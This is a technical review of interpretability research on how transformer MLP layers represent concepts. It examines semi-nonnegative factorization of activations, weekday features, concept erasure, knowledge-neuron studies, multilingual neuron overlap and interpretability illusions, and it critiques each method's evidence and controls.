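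Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Here ⊙ means multiplication, and it, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. The subscript + keeps a matrix's positive entries, and − keeps the absolute values of its negative ones. The numerator minus the denominator is ZᵀA − ZᵀZY, the direction in which changing Y reduces the squared error. A weight therefore grows if a larger value would improve the fit and shrinks if a smaller one would, but a positive weight never becomes negative.

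For example, a single feature z = (2, 1, 0, 0) might start with a weight of 0.5 on a token with activations a = (2, 1, 3, 0). Both z · a and z · z are 5, so the first update multiplies the weight by √(5/(0.5 × 5)), or about 1.41, raising it to 0.71. Further updates raise it to 0.84 and 0.92, and it approaches 1. The feature then accounts for the activations of the first two neurons, leaving the third for another feature.

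After the last round, the map fⱼ = Vzⱼ turns each feature into a direction in the residual stream.

This last step is exact because it relies only on claim (a), that the layer's output is a weighted sum of V's columns. The approximation A ≈ ZY with a small k assumes claim (b), that a modest number of features can replace the neurons, and the 1% rule requires each feature to have its own small set of neurons. The method relies twice on claim (d), that similar inputs activate similar neurons. A few hundred columns can describe thousands of tokens only if many tokens share patterns, and the researchers name each feature after the tokens on which it has the largest weights. No step uses claim (c), that concepts add in the residual stream, so the BERT study by Yun and colleagues supports only the motivation for the method.

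### Parts or whole words

Suppose a layer has four neurons with these activations on three words:

| | "day" | "Monday" | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The table is the matrix A. One factorization uses a shared feature (2, 1, 0, 0), with weight 1 on all three words, and two specific features, (0, 0, 3, 0) for "Monday" and (0, 0, 0, 3) for "Tuesday". "Monday" is then the sum of a day part and a Monday part:

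(2, 1, 3, 0) = (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3, 0)

This reproduces A exactly, with no negative weights. So do three whole-word features, (2, 1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 3), each with weight 1 on its own word and 0 on the others. This second version uses the same number of features, but "Monday" is a single feature rather than a sum of several.

There are also infinitely many factorizations in between. For any t up to 1, the Monday feature can be (2t, t, 3, 0), because adding 1 − t times the day feature gives (2, 1, 3, 0). Setting t to 0 gives the parts, and setting it to 1 gives the whole word. Negative values also work. If t = −1, the Monday feature is (−2, −1, 3, 0), and "Monday" is this feature plus twice the day feature. Ordinary non-negative factorization rules out negative values of t because it also forbids negative entries in Z. Allowing negative entries suits real activations better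 but leaves more possible factorizations.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, describe the general problem. If B is any invertible matrix, then

(ZB)(B⁻¹Y) = ZY

so the features ZB with the weights B⁻¹Y fit as well as the original pair. In SNMF, any such B is allowed as long as B⁻¹Y has no negative entries. This differs from the problem in the toy networks, where the feature directions were known and the difficulty was to recover the weights. Here the directions themselves are in doubt.

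The researcher's limit on the number of neurons per feature can determine whether the algorithm returns parts or whole words. With a limit of two, the parts still fit exactly, but the whole-word feature (2, 1, 3, 0) has to lose its second entry and no longer fits exactly. With a limit of three, both versions fit. The 143 neurons allowed per feature in Llama could easily hold both a shared group and a specific one.

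### When the factors are unique

Dorrell and colleagues prove when a related method recovers the true features. The method is an autoencoder with non-negative hidden units that must reproduce the data exactly while keeping the squared size of its activity and weights as small as possible. Their condition treats each token as a point in a space with one axis for the true weight of each feature. The points' convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all, must enclose a certain ellipse and may touch it only along the axes. The ellipse's shape depends on the features' ranges and correlations and on the angles between their directions. They call this condition tight scattering and summarise it as the data being "rectangular enough". They believe it is the first necessary and sufficient condition for any form of SNMF.

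The possible combinations of a general concept and a special case of it do not form a rectangle, because one corner is always empty. A text can involve a day without Monday, or both, or neither, but never Monday without a day. This is enough to prevent the autoencoder from separating the two concepts cleanly. Let s₁ and s₂ be the true weights of the day part and the Monday part, each 0 or 1, and let their directions be perpendicular and equally long. Since s₂ is 1 only when s₁ is, a hidden unit could carry s₁ − t·s₂ instead of s₁ without ever becoming negative. For small t, this reduces the average squared activity by an amount proportional to t, while adjusting the weights raises the loss only by an amount proportional to t². Some mixing therefore always gives a lower loss than none.

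The theorem does not apply directly to the algorithm of Shafran and colleagues, which limits the number of neurons instead of using such penalties. But the same corner is missing when their algorithm is applied to weekdays.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, mentions another condition, separability, which applies to ordinary non-negative factorization. It requires each feature to appear in at least one sufficiently pure example. In the four-neuron layer, only the whole-word features meet this condition, because the Monday part never occurs without the day part. Assuming separability makes the factorization unique, but it can favour the one in which concepts do not add.

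### Detecting a concept

To test whether their features match concepts, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe what the tokens with the largest weights on a feature have in common. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, responds to the word "resonate", and another to phrases about historical records. GPT-4o-mini then wrote five sentences that express the description and five that do not. For each sentence, the researchers computed the cosine between the feature and the layer's activations on every token and kept the highest value. A feature's detection score is

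log(average for matching sentences / average for neutral sentences)

More than 75% of the features scored above zero. This is a low bar, because a feature needs to be only slightly more similar to the matching sentences, and about half would score above zero even if the descriptions were unrelated to the features. The average scores are more informative. In Llama, with 100 features per layer, they were 2.99 in layer 0, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in layer 31. If the logarithm is natural, these correspond to typical ratios of about 20, 2.2, 10 and 1.6.

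Shafran and colleagues suggest that layer 0 scores so well because its input has passed through fewer attention layers and mixes fewer concepts. A simpler explanation is that the activations in this layer mostly reflect the current word, which is easy to detect. A randomised network would be a useful control, as it was for autoencoders.

The SNMF features scored about as well as, and sometimes better than, features from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of sparse autoencoders for MLP outputs. They also beat autoencoders with 100 features that the researchers trained on the same 200 sentences. Both comparisons are somewhat uneven. The public autoencoders learned many thousands of features from general text, and the researchers tested 100 of those features at random. The SNMF features came from sentences written by GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the test sentences. The small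 autoencoders had very little training data. Their features were active too often under weak sparsity pressure, and many were never active under strong pressure. The researchers trained 252 of these small autoencoders to find usable settings.

Increasing k from 100 to 400 improved the scores in most layers but lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Shafran and colleagues suggest that k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer.

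### Steering with one feature

For the steering test, the researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that" and added a feature's direction f to the stream or subtracted it. They used seven strengths, set by how far the model's predictions moved from their usual values, and sampled eight continuations for each strength and sign, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well it expressed the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best combination of strength and sign.

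SNMF features did better than both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that averages a layer's vectors over 72 sentences about a concept and subtracts the average over 72 neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues argue that this method also picks up other concepts that happen to be in the sentences about the chosen concept, especially in early layers, where the vectors still differ greatly from word to word.

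The absolute scores are low, however. On a scale with a maximum of 2, SNMF on Llama averaged 0.10 in layer 0, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in layer 31. In early layers, steering often expresses the concept but ruins the text's fluency. The model's ratings seem reliable, since they had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on 50 examples.

In later layers, the test is also partly circular, because the description of a feature comes from the words whose scores f raises or lowers most when multiplied by the model's final matrix. If f raises the scores of "coffee" and "tea", the description will be about drinks, and adding f will make the model more likely to write about drinks. A high score on the test confirms that later layers do not undo this direct effect, but provides little evidence that the group of neurons represents drinks in ordinary text. The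 competing methods went through the same procedure, so the circularity does not explain why SNMF did better.

Steering scores were highest with a strict limit on neurons per feature. In layer 23 of Llama, the score was 0.45 when each feature kept 1% of the neurons, 0.41 at 5% and 0.34 at 10%. Shafran and colleagues describe 1% as optimal for detection too, but in their results the 10% setting had the highest average detection score in four of the six layers. The differences were small compared with the spread among features. The detection results therefore give no clear reason to prefer the 1% limit, which would favour parts over whole words.

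Three ways of choosing the initial values for Z and Y also led to similar scores. The runs may still have found different features, since different factorizations can fit equally well.

Shafran and colleagues infer from the steering results that the MLP works through additive updates made up of interpretable sets of neurons. Claim (a) implies that the updates are additive however the neurons are grouped, so the results can only be evidence about whether the sets are interpretable. Steering with one feature at a time also cannot show what happens when two concepts occur together.

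### Neurons shared by the days of the week

The weekday experiment comes closer to testing how concepts combine. Shafran and colleagues factored GPT-2's activations on 200 sentences about units of time. They chose this subject because earlier work had found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle. They obtained one feature for each day and counted how many of the strongest neurons each pair of features had in common. The seven features shared many neurons with one another but few with randomly chosen features. The Monday to Friday features shared more with one another than with the weekend features, and the Saturday and Sunday features shared more with each other than with the other five.

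The factorization therefore returned whole-word features, like (2, 1, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 3) in the four-neuron example, rather than a shared day part and seven specific parts. The researchers found the shared part by comparing these features.

They then amplified two kinds of neurons in GPT-2 Large, again with the prompt "I think that". The shared neurons belong to all seven weekday features, and each day's exclusive neurons belong to that day's feature alone. The table shows how much the score (logit) of each day's token changed:

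| Amplified neurons | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
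| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |

The shared neurons raised the scores of all seven days by similar amounts, from 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day's score, and they lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which raised Wednesday by 0.6, and Saturday's, which raised Sunday by 0.7. Some days' neurons worked mainly by lowering the other scores. Tuesday's raised Tuesday by only 0.5 but lowered every other day by at least 2.2. This still raises Tuesday clearly relative to the other days, since only the differences between scores matter.

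For the same reason, the result for the shared neurons is incomplete. The rise for the weekdays matters only to the extent that other words rose less, and the published figures cover only the seven weekday tokens. They also don't compare the shared neurons with an equally large group of randomly chosen neurons.

A test of addition would also need a run that amplified the shared neurons and one day's exclusive neurons together. Shafran and colleagues report only separate runs. If the effects add, amplifying both the shared neurons and Monday's exclusive neurons should raise "Monday" by 5.8 + 2.0 = 7.8 and "Tuesday" by 5.7 − 0.8 = 4.9. Any difference between these sums and the measured joint effect would measure the interaction between the two amplifications.

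Even this experiment would reveal little about the MLP layer itself, because the two groups have no neurons in common. Amplifying both by fixed amounts changes the layer's output by exactly the sum of the separate changes, so any interaction would have to come from later layers or from the normalisation. A test of claim (c) would instead compare the vectors for different texts, using two concepts that can each occur without the other, such as the day and the language of the text.

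### Merging features into broader ones

To study how specific features relate to general ones, Shafran and colleagues applied the factorization repeatedly. After factoring A ≈ Z₀Y₀, they factored the features themselves, Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁, and so on, with 400, 200, 100 and finally 50 features. They then adjusted all the matrices together by gradient descent to bring their product as close as possible to A. In GPT-2 Small, features for single days merged into features for the middle and the end of the week, and these merged into one for the days of the week. The reverse happens in sparse autoencoders when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several. Shafran and colleagues take the merging as support for the view that such splitting reflects how the model combines neurons and need not be a by-product of autoencoder training.

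They selected the published hierarchies by hand, but also ran a broader test. They generated 873 sentences about 50 nouns and their parts or members, such as cars and tyres, and factored the activations into 500 features and then 200. For each broad feature with at least two narrower ones beneath it, they measured what share of the ten tokens each narrow feature promoted most were also among the broad feature's top 50. The share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated features. They call this strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the MLP and is not an artefact of the method.

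That control is too weak to support the conclusion. The update rule makes each broad feature a linear combination of the narrower ones, apart from the later adjustments and the limit on neurons. Averaging any two unrelated features would also produce a feature that promotes many of the tokens each of them promotes. A fairer control would factor or average random groups of narrow features and measure the same overlap.

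The narrow features under one broad feature also promoted almost entirely different tokens, with an overlap of about 1%, hardly more than for random features. Weekdays probably behave differently. If the effects in the table above add, the Monday feature as a whole would raise each of the other days by more than 4, as well as "Monday" itself, so the lists for different days should overlap considerably. The large group of neurons that the weekdays share may therefore not be typical.

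### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure is a harder test than steering. It changes a model's weights to remove knowledge of one topic while keeping everything else, which works only if the topic has a separable part in the model's calculations. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) used SNMF to erase 18 topics, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

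For each topic, they factored the MLP activations on 300 sentences about it and 300 unrelated ones. They kept features whose average weight was at least about twice as large on the topic's own tokens, and had a language model confirm that each one fitted. They then removed the features' directions from both matrices of each MLP layer, editing only neurons that belong to the feature. For a direction f of length 1, the edit to a neuron's column v is

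v ← v − δ(f · v)f

With δ = 1, the column loses exactly its component along f.

The selection shows that neurons can fire together on a topic without promoting words related to it. In Llama, an average of 90 features per topic, counted over all layers, qualified based on the tokens that activate them, but only 11 qualified based on the words they promote.

Suslik and colleagues also propose EMBER, which edits the token embeddings from which the residual stream starts. It writes each embedding as a weighted sum of features plus an error, and subtracts the terms that belong to the topic. The weights may be negative, so this is not SNMF, but it applies the additive premise more directly. The table compares SNMF with two existing methods, CRISP, which uses sparse autoencoders, and RMU, which pushes the model's vectors for the topic towards random ones. It gives the percentage of correct answers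 on multiple-choice questions, where guessing yields 25%:

| Method | Gemma: erased topic | Gemma: similar topics | Llama: erased topic | Llama: similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 73.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 |
| SNMF | 43.7 | 69.9 | 43.8 | 75.1 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 36.9 | 76.6 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 22.8 | 78.0 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7 | 77.8 | 29.1 | 76.4 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 26.9 | 79.2 |
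| RMU + EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 22.2 | 81.6 |

On its own, SNMF removed the least knowledge of the topic and did the most damage to similar topics, though it was sometimes barely worse than the next-worst method. Its groups of neurons evidently hold much of what the model knows about a topic, along with some related knowledge.

SNMF looks better when someone tries to restore the erased knowledge. After Suslik and colleagues retrained the edited models on a few paragraphs about the topic, Llama edited with SNMF and EMBER answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% for RMU and 76% for CRISP. Adding EMBER to those two methods lowered their scores to 47% and 52%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the embeddings.

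EMBER's own results are more relevant to addition because they show that its effect depends on which direction one subtracts as well as on which tokens one edits. Used alone, EMBER reduced accuracy on the topic to 49.4% in Gemma and 45.8% in Llama. Replacing the same embeddings with the average embedding left accuracy at 62.8% and 69.6%, and adding random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edits left it at 62.2% and 76.9%. In one example, Gemma could no longer say who the main character of Harry Potter is but still answered a question about Prince Harry correctly, even though both questions contain the edited token "Harry".

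However, δ values above 1 often worked better, although they subtract more than the factorization attributes to the topic. If the fitted terms were the topic's full contribution, subtracting them once should be enough. The factorization may miss part of the contribution, or the extra subtraction may compensate for knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

### Comparisons on other models and at larger scale

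*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) includes semi-nonnegative factorization as a baseline on DINOv2, an image model. The paper's own method splits each neuron into several subunits. It collects the inputs that activate the neuron most, groups them by which neurons in the previous layer contributed, and divides the neuron's incoming weights among the groups. The subunits always add up to the original neuron, so the network's output does not change.

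Semi-nonnegative factorization ranked first of the twelve options, and DUNE second, on the coherence of each unit's inputs, scored using image-and-language models. DUNE led on the other two measures of how well units match single concepts. But the factorization reproduced only 57% of the variance in the layer's activations, compared with 85% to 90% for most of the newer autoencoders. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, the model classified 78.3% of images correctly, down from 84.3%. Bağcı and colleagues also list the factorization as unstable, meaning that repeated runs give different features, as expected if many factorizations fit about equally well.

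These numbers may not carry over to the MLP activations of language models, but they show that a factorization can produce features that look coherent while leaving out much of what the layer represents. Shafran and colleagues score detection and steering but do not report how closely ZY matches A. DUNE's perfect reconstruction does not prove that its subunits are real, because any way of dividing a neuron's weights gives subunits that add up to the neuron.

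The main limitation of the evidence for SNMF so far is the small number of features tested. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 per layer in their benchmarks, far fewer than the layer has neurons, so they did not test the method where a model stores more features than it has dimensions. They say that larger factorizations need further engineering and that a different optimisation method might help. In a survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that SNMF features compete with those of sparse autoencoders in small-scale evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Shafran and Geva co-wrote the survey, so its assessment is not independent.

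## Whether similar inputs activate similar neurons

The factorization Shafran and colleagues use relies on claim (d), that inputs expressing similar concepts activate similar neurons. Part of the claim holds for any MLP layer, trained or not, because a small change in the layer's input can cause only a small change in its activations. The rest depends on the weights and thresholds the neurons learned in training.

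### What continuity guarantees

Let h and h′ be the vectors that enter a layer on two different tokens. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the activations of neuron i differ by at most |kᵢ · (h − h′)|. For all the neurons together,

‖a(h) − a(h′)‖ ≤ ‖K‖ · ‖h − h′‖

where ‖K‖ is the largest factor by which the first matrix K stretches any vector. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz bound. Biases cancel in the difference, and smoother functions such as GELU only add a factor of about 1.13. The argument doesn't mention concepts or features at all.

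The bound is informative only when the inputs are already close. In a layer with random weights, rows of length 1 and four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, ‖K‖ is about 3, and an input of length 1 produces an activation vector of length about 1.41. ReLU activations are never negative, so two such vectors can be at most 2 apart. The bound therefore places no further limit on the activations once the inputs are more than 2/3 apart, an angle of about 39 degrees. Two texts that share a concept may well differ by more than that, because a token's vector also reflects the word, its position and the rest of the text.

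For a gated MLP, no single constant works for all inputs. Suppose that the stream has one dimension and both of a neuron's weights are 1. With ReLU as σ, its activation on a positive input h is h². Moving h from 1 to 1.1 changes the activation by 0.21, but moving it from 10 to 10.1 changes it by 2.01. If no input is longer than R, the change in one neuron is at most

(1 + L) · ‖gᵢ‖ · ‖uᵢ‖ · R · ‖h − h′‖

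where L is the constant for σ (1 for ReLU, about 1.1 for the SiLU function common in newer models). Llama and Gemma models normalise the vector before it enters the MLP, which limits its length, so they do have a bound of this kind.

### The overlap that random weights produce

Some overlap between active neurons arises without any training. Cho and Saul calculated in 2009 how similar the activations of two inputs are in a very wide ReLU layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases. If the angle between the inputs is θ, the cosine similarity of the activation vectors is

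(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

A neuron that is active on one input is also active on the other with probability 1 − θ/π. In a gated layer whose two sets of weights are random and independent, the similarity is the same formula multiplied by cos θ. This gives the following values:

| Angle between inputs | Similarity, ReLU | Share of active neurons in common, ReLU | Similarity, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
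| 30° | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In a random ReLU layer, two unrelated inputs at right angles to each other share half their active neurons. Measured overlap is evidence about concepts only if it exceeds this kind of baseline.

The right baseline depends on how often the neurons fire. If each neuron is active on a share p of inputs, two unrelated inputs have a share p of their active neurons in common. This would be 10% to 50% for the model that Geva and colleagues studied, if all its neurons fired equally often. Unequal rates raise the baseline. Suppose one neuron in twenty always fires, and the others each fire independently on 5% of tokens. About 10% of the neurons are then active at a time, but two unrelated tokens share 54% of their active neurons. Using the measured overlap between unrelated inputs in the same layer as the baseline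 accounts for these unequal rates.

### Why one shared concept is not enough

Training can also make the overlap smaller than random weights would. For example, a ReLU neuron might receive 1 from each of two concepts and have a bias of −1.5. The total is −0.5 when only one concept is present, so the neuron stays inactive, and 0.5 when both are present, so it activates.

A whole layer can work this way. Suppose "French", "legal" and "sport" have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the layer has one such neuron for each pair of concepts. A French legal text activates only the French–legal neuron, and a French sports text only the French–sport neuron. The texts share one concept, so their vectors are 60 degrees apart, and a random layer would give their activations a similarity of 0.61. In this layer the similarity is 0, even though each text's vector is exactly the sum of its concept vectors.

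Claim (d) therefore needs three further assumptions. First, the shared concepts must make up enough of each vector, or drive their neurons strongly enough, to lift those neurons above their thresholds. Second, the other concepts in the text must not push those neurons back below their thresholds. Third, the layer must always use the same neurons for a concept, which has to be assumed because different sets of neurons could produce the same output. If all three hold, two French texts will both activate the French neurons. Most of their other neurons may still differ, so these assumptions guarantee the claim only for part of the activation pattern.

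The same thresholds determine whether activations add. A ReLU layer is a linear map plus a constant as long as none of its neurons switches between on and off. If the vectors for the four inputs in an interaction term add, their activations also add when all four inputs turn on the same neurons. Any interaction must therefore come from neurons that switch, like the French–legal neuron.

Each on–off pattern corresponds to a polytope, a flat-sided region of the input space. Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed in 2022 using these regions instead of directions as a unit of analysis. On their account, inputs with the same pattern are similar in the sense that the layer applies the same linear map to them. This similarity is precise, but it needn't match a reader's idea of a shared concept.

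Methods that search for features also assume that neurons which fire together mark one concept, which is the converse of claim (d). Neither claim implies the other. Suppose every text about golf and every text about uranium activates the same two neurons. Similar texts then activate similar neurons, but the pair doesn't identify a topic. Now suppose a layer has one set of neurons for golf in questions and another for golf in statements. Each set marks golf reliably, but two texts about golf may have no active neurons in common.

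### Prompts that ask for the same fact

The most direct measurements of overlap come from differently worded prompts for the same fact. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) studied OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two open models from Meta. For each relation, such as which continent a place belongs to, it used several paraphrases written by people and two kinds of machine-made prompt. One kind consists of jumbled tokens that an algorithm selected because they produce correct answers. The other consists of vectors that don't correspond to any words.

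On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active neurons averaged 33 to 66 between two prompts of the same kind, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. It was only 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds, even though they were for the same relation. The machine-made prompts still worked, and in OPT-1.3b the jumbled ones retrieved 46.1% of the facts, compared with 28.8% for the human ones.

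Kervadec and colleagues also compared the similarity of the prompts' embeddings with the overlap in neurons:

| Prompts compared | Correlation, OPT-350m | Correlation, OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Human with jumbled tokens | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Human with free vectors | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Among the human paraphrases, prompts that are closer to each other share more neurons. Continuity alone would produce a pattern like this. These paraphrases also have many words in common, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shared words from that of shared meaning. Testing prompts that reuse the words but change the relation would help separate the two. The machine-made prompts show that a model can retrieve the same kind of fact through largely different neurons, though it is debatable whether a string of jumbled tokens "expresses" the relation in the sense of claim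 (d).

Earlier work had looked for the neurons behind single facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used BERT and 27,738 facts, each of which they turned into several fill-in-the-blank prompts. For every neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its actual value in steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons with high scores on most paraphrases of a fact, and adjusted the cut-off so that each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact. They ran the same procedure with the raw activation as the score, for comparison:

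| | Scored by effect on the answer | Scored by raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Two random sets of four neurons from BERT's 36,864 would share about 0.0005 neurons on average, so the average of 1.23 shared by facts of the same kind is far above chance. The raw activations show the problem with baselines. Even facts with different relations share almost half of their most active neurons, because some neurons respond strongly to nearly every prompt. Switching off the most active neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.47%, compared with 29.03% for the neurons selected by their effect on the answer.

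These figures cannot show that paraphrases share neurons, because Dai and colleagues assumed that they do. Their method keeps only neurons that recur across paraphrases and discards the rest as false positives. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the assumption by finding the neurons for each paraphrase separately. It then calculated what share of all the neurons found for a fact came up for more than one paraphrase, and classified facts with a low share as inconsistent. By all three methods of finding neurons, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. The average share for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 was 3%. Even consistent facts averaged only 16% to 19%.

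Interventions supported the distinction. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for one wording of a fact in Llama 3, the erasure affected other wordings about as much as the original if the fact was consistent (scores of 0.30 and 0.28). For inconsistent facts, the score was 0.34 on the original wording but 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

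This is strong evidence against fixed neurons for each fact, but weaker evidence against claim (d). The sets contain only the neurons with the largest estimated effects on the answer. If hundreds of neurons each contribute a little, two paraphrases could activate nearly all the same neurons and still differ in which ones have the largest effects. The overlaps of 33 to 66 in the OPT models suggest that activations may agree more than these short lists do, although the models and measures differ.

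*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) offers another reason why the lists might differ. It describes "degenerate" knowledge neurons, pairs in which switching off either neuron has no significant effect on the answer but switching off both does. It interprets both neurons as storing the same fact. Such redundancy would let a model use different neurons for one concept. But the test also picks out pairs whose effects simply add. If switching off each neuron lowered the answer's probability by 3%, and the cut-off for a significant effect were 5%, neither neuron would pass alone but the two together would.

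In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. In BERT, the method found one neuron for both singular determiners ("this" and "that") and another for both plural ones ("these" and "those"). Switching off these neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word the model ranked first. The neurons found for facts also followed superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Claim (d) doesn't require the neurons to store knowledge, though. The two grammatical neurons are a good example of the claim because sentences with different nouns rely on the same neuron when they share a grammatical number.

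Agreement may be higher for larger parts of a model. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces the circuit a model uses to rate texts, meaning the components involved and the connections between them. When the researchers reworded the instructions for one task on Qwen2.5-7B, 74.9% of the connections found in either the old or the new circuit were in both. The overlap was 65% to 70% between circuits from two halves of the original data, and under 5% for random connections. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than a new sample of texts did. Renaming the prompt's field labels reduced the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points. The components in such a circuit need not be single neurons, so these figures don't conflict with the low agreement on individual facts.

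### One sentence in ten languages

Translations separate meaning from wording better than paraphrases do, because they change almost all the words. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, the same inputs in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Russian and Thai. They recorded which neurons had positive activations on the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. For each input, a neuron could be active in all ten languages, in several, in only one or in none.

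Inactive neurons were the most common type. The shares of the other types depended on the task. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, far more neurons were active in all ten languages than in a test of factual recall, where more were active in only some. If neurons fired independently in each language, even a neuron that is active half the time would have only a 0.1% chance of being active in all ten, so a noticeable share of neurons active in all ten is well above what chance would produce.

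Neurons that are always on would also produce this result. Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron kept its type on every example, which rules out a large group of neurons that never switch off, but some neurons could still be on for nearly all inputs. Comparing translations of different inputs would show how much of the sharing depends on meaning. The last token also carries information about the task, such as the fact that an answer comes next, so prompts for the same task would share some neurons even if their sentences had nothing in common.

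Disabling the neurons active in all ten languages cut the model's performance by up to 91.6%. This drop is expected if those neurons carry the common meaning, but also if they do something that every input requires.

Results differ on whether similar languages share more neurons. In the factual task, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers of BLOOMZ. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports more overlap within language families in Mistral and Vicuna, and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also finds more between similar languages. These two papers select neurons tied to a particular language, then compare the sets. In the second paper, the effect is strongest for neurons that move the model's vectors from a space shared by all languages into the output language's space.

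The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Neurons selected for a language represent the text being in French or in Spanish. These are similar concepts in the sense of claim (d), like the weekdays that share neurons in GPT-2. The count on BLOOMZ includes every active neuron, and most of these may have nothing to do with the language.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

The converse claim, from neurons to concepts, is harder to establish because a neuron's apparent meaning depends on which texts a researcher examines. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with four sets of sentences, one from Quora questions, two from Wikipedia and one from novels. Its "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's last-layer vector for a special token that summarises the sentence, not neurons in an MLP's hidden layer, but researchers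 often interpret both in the same way.

The Quora questions that most activated coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia set, the sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking documents, business cards and radios out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one collection would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the coordinate represents.

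Annotators examined the top ten sentences for 25 random coordinates. The problem was general, as each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% for random sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the space, so a clear pattern doesn't indicate that the model uses a direction.

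Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of the space. A simple linear classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy, which shows that each occupies its own region. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. Some directions track a word or topic in every collection, but others do so in only one. Shafran and colleagues chose their features from as few as 200 sentences about a narrow set of concepts, so they risk this problem unless they test the features on a different kind of text.

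### Neurons that specialise in a cluster

Neurons can still become selective when selectivity helps the network fit the data. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with one hidden layer on clustered artificial data. Each cluster c has a centre μ꜀ and a direction v꜀, and within a cluster the target depends on the input x only through v꜀ · x. The network must identify each input's cluster and apply that cluster's rule without being given cluster labels.

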